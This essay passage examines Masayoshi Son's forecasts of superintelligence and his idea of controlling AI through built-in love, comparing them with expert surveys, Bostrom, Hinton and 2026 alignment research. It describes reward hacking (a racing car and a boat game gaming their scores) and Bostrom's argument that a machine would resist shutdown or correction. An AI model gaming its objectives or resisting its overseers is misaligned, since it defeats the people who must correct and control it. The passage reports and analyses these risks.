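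Researchers expected a longer wait. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050, with superintelligence less than 30 years later. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. Another 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and he suspected that other specialists would be more cautious.

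*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, less than a year before Son's Barcelona speech. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The team asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The team then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

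| Forecast | Year made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI; merger with machines | 2029; 2045 |
| Survey of four expert groups | 2012–13 | Machines can do most human jobs | 50% by 2040–2050; 90% by 2075 |
| Son | 2015–17 | IQ of 10,000; the singularity | 2045–2047 |
| Survey of machine-learning researchers | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2025; 50% by 2061 |
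| Walsh's survey | 2017 | Machines can do most human jobs | 50% by 2061 (AI experts) or 2065 (roboticists) |

Son's forecast date was about 15 years earlier than the typical machine-learning researcher's, and he was predicting more capable AI than the 2016 survey's threshold required. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching that threshold.

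However, these surveys are a shaky standard for judging Son. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a nearly identical question, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date moved from 45 years away to 122. Answers also varied by region. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, the same figure as Son's, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey conducted in late 2019, still put the 50% date for human-level machines at 2060.

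### The date seen from December 2026

Son's date is still about 20 years away and now looks too late, if anything. The closest thing to his self-programming computer is AI that helps to build AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. OpenAI said early versions of its GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to diagnose problems in the model's own training. The respondents Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected that automating the job of AI researcher would take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Writing code is only part of that job, and Anthropic said its models could not yet design and develop a successor by themselves.

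Progress has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict unseen computer code. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Chips didn't start improving seven times faster, so better chips can't be the whole explanation, though larger training runs may be part of it. In November, AP (2026) reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is uncertain, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

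The people running this research talk about the next few years. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Pachocki and Kaplan are already discussing limits that would hold back new models until researchers can monitor them better, which suggests they expect Son's threshold before the 2040s. Both work for companies that gain when people think their models are powerful, but the speed of change since 2025 makes their view more plausible than the 2016 median.

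### Son's later forecasts

Son has moved his predicted date much closer. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reports that in October 2023 he predicted artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks, within ten years, and AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030. By June 2024 he had lowered the 2030 figure to "one to 10 times smarter than humans" and predicted AI "10,000 times smarter" by 2035, according to AI News (2024). Quartz reported that he now expected many AI models to work together like neurons in a brain. In 2010 he had compared a neuron to a single transistor.

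In 2015, Son's figure of 10,000 was an IQ, which is 100 times the average score. In 2024, it meant 10,000 times smarter than an average person. If IQ scores could be multiplied, that would be an IQ of one million, so the later claim is 100 times bigger, and Son also brought the date forward by at least ten years. "Times smarter" is even vaguer than IQ, which at least refers to a test. It could mean speed, in which case a machine would do in an hour what takes a person about five working years. Son said only that general AI would match a human genius, at up to ten times an average person, and that superintelligence would be 10,000 times beyond human ability.

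In June 2026 he shortened the forecast again and said superintelligence was coming "in the next two years". According to Quartz (2026), he told CNBC that he had privately expected it in four years and had deliberately given a more cautious figure of ten. If that is true, his private date has stayed at about 2028, but he disclosed it only afterwards. His reason had also changed, because he had learned from OpenAI that one AI model was designing another, and he expected each to produce a smarter successor. This is the runaway process in Vinge's version of the singularity, which Son's early slides had left out. Far more of his money also depended on the forecast than in 2017. By October 2026 he had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, according to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026).

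By then his investment plan had shifted toward the hardware that AI runs on. At SoftBank's 2026 shareholders' meeting he said he wanted to control the "4 corners" of superintelligence, which Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* lists as models, chips, robotics and AI infrastructure. The trillion connected devices are not among them, although robots would carry their own sensors.

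In an October 2026 podcast by the investment firm Blackstone, the host asked Son about AI 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years. Son replied that AI a thousand times smarter was beyond doubt, but gave no date of his own, according to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*. He also recalled that at 17 he saw a photograph of a microprocessor and expected such chips to overtake the human brain in about 50 years, a forecast he said had proved "completely correct". SoftBank's *Message from Our CEO* (2025) dates that photograph to January 1975, which puts the 50-year mark in 2025, about 20 years earlier than the date he gave in his speeches of 2015 to 2017.

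## Partner or danger: Son's view of risk and control

In his 2010 talk, Son said he expected that self-programming computers would start a serious debate about whether humans should allow something smarter than themselves to exist, and whether people would "lose control of computers". In SoftBank's written version of the talk, he likens this debate to the one over cloned sheep, which was about how far science should go.

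Son had already given his audience a reason for optimism. He reminded them of the Luddites, early 19th-century English textile workers who smashed the machines they feared would take their jobs, and pointed out that people now live longer and more safely because of machines. The comparison works better for jobs than for control, because a steam engine never had goals of its own. Son also called computers "inexorably ever-evolving". He took it for granted that someone would build smarter machines, so his question was how to live with them.

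### The car that learned to crash

One of Son's 2010 slides describes a car with AI that "learned to crush into the driving course to drive faster". "Crush" is almost certainly a mistake for "crash". SoftBank's written version of the talk and the passages Quartz translated both omit Son's spoken explanation. SoftBank's *The Digest Version Of "Next 30-Year Vision"* is a six-minute cut of the two-hour talk and has no transcript. It is therefore unclear what the car hit, or whether it was real or simulated.

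The slide's position in the deck suggests that Son meant it as a warning. It comes just after a slide in which he calls the "symbiosis between humankind and computer" SoftBank's biggest theme, and just before the one on cloned sheep. Most likely, someone had set a learning program the goal of driving fast without accounting for anything else a driver cares about. Such a program tries many actions and keeps the ones that raise its score. If the score measures only speed, and the car loses less time by scraping a barrier than by braking for a bend, the program learns to scrape the barrier.

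AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Their program learned to play a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. The behavior came from what the score rewarded, not from misuse or a malfunction.

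Son seems to have understood the general problem. He told shareholders that SoftBank did not want computers that "mechanically achieve their goals", in Quartz's translation.

### Love as a means of control

Son's solution was to add emotion to the brain computer's knowledge (its data) and wisdom (its algorithms). He said that emotion supplies the goal in the human brain, and that knowledge and wisdom only serve desires that come from emotion, such as the desire for food or sleep. A computer with only data and algorithms would therefore still need a goal.

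Son then ranked the desires in a pyramid, with physical needs at the bottom, self-accomplishment above them and love at the top. The written version adds a level just above physical needs, where reason teaches people not to trample on others. The pyramid resembles the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, except that Maslow put love in the middle and self-fulfilment at the top.

Finally, Son claimed that higher desires restrain lower ones. "Love controls our naked, most instinctive desires," he said. He concluded that giving a computer higher emotions such as kindness and love "will actually lead to control". He seems to have meant mostly self-control, with the machine holding back because it cares about people.

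This is a serious answer, because a machine far smarter than its guards might find a way around any restriction, whereas one that wanted people to do well would use its extra intelligence to help them. But Son was describing human beings, who inherit both their appetites and their affections from social animals. Even in humans, love is an unreliable restraint, since people lie and kill for those they love. Son acknowledged on a later slide in the same deck that people "get hurt by love". He also gave no method for turning kindness into something a computer could follow.

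In June 2010, Son described emotion as something people would decide whether to give a computer. By November, in the interview that SiliconANGLE reported, he expected it to emerge by itself from a learning machine with a large enough database. His example was a child who learns to fear death, then learns that snake bites can kill, and so comes to fear snakes. If emotions arise this way, nobody chooses which ones a machine develops, and a machine that linked facts as the child does might learn to fear its off switch.

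### Pepper

In June 2015, SoftBank began selling Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels with artificial emotions. Pepper came from the French firm Aldebaran, which SoftBank had acquired in 2012. SoftBank's July 2015 slides called Pepper the world's first robot with emotions and showed how they worked. A neural network turned sights, sounds, news, sports results and the weather into simulated levels of dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, chemicals that affect mood in people. The balance between the three determined whether Pepper was in a positive or negative state, and produced moods such as joy, relief or anxiety. Pepper's simulated mood fell when people left it alone and improved when they praised it.

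Pepper's moods belong near the bottom of Son's pyramid because they track comfort and attention, not kindness. The diagrams also don't show how a mood would change the robot's goals, though changing goals was the whole purpose of emotion in the 2010 scheme. Pepper was therefore never a test of love as a means of control, and it was too limited to need controlling.

Son still wanted to extend the idea. SoftBank closed its July 2016 slides with a plan to give emotions to "all things" and announced joint research on emotion AI. It did not name its partner in the slides, but a press release that day identified it as Honda. The two companies wanted cars that could detect a driver's feelings from conversation, sensors and cameras, and respond with feelings of their own.

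Pepper sold poorly. A home model cost 198,000 yen, while businesses could hire one for 55,000 yen a month, which SoftBank called a "monthly salary" on its slide. According to a Fortune article (Hyuga and Alpeyev, 2021), the robot could keep eye contact and make limited small talk but never caught on, and people at its debut often asked whether it could vacuum. SoftBank released a floor-cleaning robot in 2018.

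SoftBank stopped making Pepper in August 2020 after unsold robots piled up, according to The Star's *SoftBank halts production of US$1,800 Pepper humanoid robot* (2021). Hyuga and Alpeyev give Reuters' total of 27,000 robots made. Robophilosophy's *NAO Robotics SA* gives 17,000 and adds that the robots sold out in 2024. The Reuters figure is probably better because it dates from the time of the shutdown. By that count, SoftBank made one Pepper for every 370,000 of the 10 billion robots Son had forecast for 2040. Aldebaran later went bankrupt, and in July 2025 the Chinese company Maxvision bought the rights to Pepper, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025).

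### From the machine's goals to human misuse

Son presented the danger most starkly in the 2015 deck. After 40-odd slides on business growth, he introduced the singularity, asked what our future would be and gave two answers on separate slides, "Evolution?" and "Ruin?". On the slides that follow, he promised a world with plentiful resources and no language barriers or traffic accidents, where people can love each other forever, but the slides include no reason to expect that outcome over ruin.

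The same deck covers jobs at more length. Citing the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne, Son said computers could automate 47% of jobs, and he listed loan officers, referees and cashiers among those at risk. He advised companies to move people into design and other creative work, because AI was poor at unfamiliar problems, art and inventing new technology. That was a fair description of AI in 2015, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI with an IQ of 10,000 that he had shown two slides earlier, or with his 2010 prediction that computers would invent most new technologies.

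In October 2016 a reporter asked Son whether the singularity could be dangerous. He compared it to fire, which improves life if people use it properly, and called it "a double-edged sword", according to VentureBeat. He said it "could be super dangerous" if used "in the wrong way".

Son described hacking in more detail than any other danger. In his slides for ARM's developer conference, he named security as the most important key to the Internet of Things (SoftBank, 2016). VentureBeat reported that he told the audience a car already had about 1,000 chips, none of them secure, and that someone could plant a virus and crash every car on the highway at once. He had a commercial interest in the subject, because SoftBank now owned ARM, whose designs include a feature that walls off trusted software from the rest of a chip, but the weakness was real and he was right to press it. Secure chips would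 not have prevented the crash on his 2010 slide, though, because that car would have crashed without an attacker, even with its program running perfectly.

He closed that speech by asking the developers whether they would rather eat or be eaten. The question drew on his Cambrian comparison and presented the danger as falling behind, which is a reason to build faster. It also fits badly with the idea of AI as a partner.

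In Barcelona in February 2017, "partner" became Son's main word for superintelligence. Shead reports in *This Japanese Billionaire Thinks Computers Will Be Smarter Than Humans* that Son said it would be a partner if people used it in good spirits and a risk if they misused it. In an exchange that appears in Slashdot's *Supersmart Robots Will Outnumber Humans Within 30 Years, Says SoftBank CEO* (2017), he said that whether AI became dangerous would depend on how people reacted. He also argued against delay because he thought only AI might be able to deal with threats such as climate change and nuclear war, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the Kurzweil Library. That is a good reason to want superintelligence, provided people can control it.

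By July 2017 Son was describing a narrower danger. In his message in SoftBank's *Annual Report 2017* (2017), he wrote that some feared AI as "a double-edged sword for humankind", but the threat he named was to jobs and ways of working. He said SoftBank would respond by investing to make the technology benefit everyone, aiming to maximize "human happiness and shareholder value". He did not say which would take priority if the two conflicted.

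In 2010 Son thought the danger lay in the machine's goals, which was his best idea about risk. By 2017 he thought it lay mainly in the people using the machine. This may be because his audience had changed from loyal shareholders to chip customers and fund investors, who had less reason to listen to a theory of love, but that is a guess. He still expressed part of the older view in Barcelona, where, according to VentureBeat, he said technologists had a duty to understand the implications of their work and design it to benefit people.

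His safeguards in these years were kindness built into the machine, secure devices, good faith among users and designers, and investment in beneficial uses. His slides and the press reports of his speeches contain no proposal for safety tests before release, an off switch, a regulator or a slower pace. Others were discussing such measures at the time. Shead mentions a Future of Life Institute panel that January, where Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, agreed that superintelligence was likely in the coming decades. The conference that included the panel produced a list of principles, one of which calls for strict safety and control measures on AI that improves itself.

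### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case against relying on good use in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at finding means to an end, which does not make the end kind. A superintelligence's final goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible.

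Bostrom added that very different goals lead to similar behaviour along the way. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged and has more resources. A capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist people who tried to switch it off or correct it, so its owners could lose control even if they had good intentions and nobody misused it.

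One of his examples concerns happiness, which is also the goal in SoftBank's motto, "Information Revolution — Happiness for everyone". He wrote that if programmers give a superintelligence the goal of making people happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It would do this even if it knew the programmers had meant something else, because its goal is happiness as they specified it.

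In 2010, Son agreed with Bostrom more than his later speeches suggest. Both thought that a machine's goals have to come from somewhere, and that a machine mechanically pursuing the wrong goal would be dangerous. They differed on how hard it is to supply the right goal. Son saw kindness as the "right evolutionary path" for brain computers. Bostrom thought that putting human values into a machine was an unsolved technical problem, and that people might get only one chance at it.

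This stems from a disagreement about whether greater intelligence makes a mind more considerate. In his account of the pyramid, Son said that "with a little more intellect, sociability arises", which seems to imply that it does. If that held for machines, superintelligence would be fairly safe by default. But the evidence for it comes from people, who need one another to survive, and a superintelligence might not need anyone.

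Bostrom's argument also has a gap, because the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build each one. Language models learn a detailed notion of kindness from human writing, so nobody has to write it out as code. This makes Son's plan look more practical than it did in 2014. Engineers still have to get a model to act on that notion when acting otherwise would earn a better score.

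### Maternal instincts and trained character

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, took a position close to Son's in August 2025. At a conference in Las Vegas, he argued that trying to keep superintelligent AI submissive would fail, and that developers should give it maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

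Son and Hinton both wanted safety to come from the machine's affection for people. Hinton was far less confident, having put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, and he admitted that he did not know how to build the instincts he wanted. His analogy of a mother and her baby also has a weakness, because a mother constantly overrules her baby for its own good. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same event, rejected the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

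By 2026, researchers had some evidence on whether training can give a machine a good character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits.

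This is encouraging for Son's general approach. The model's good conduct in giving advice carried over to its own choices, which is roughly what Son hoped kindness would do. But the experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the model had anything like an emotion. People could also still test and retrain these models.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Son's plan needs training to generalize much better than this, because a superintelligence would face situations nobody had thought to train it for.
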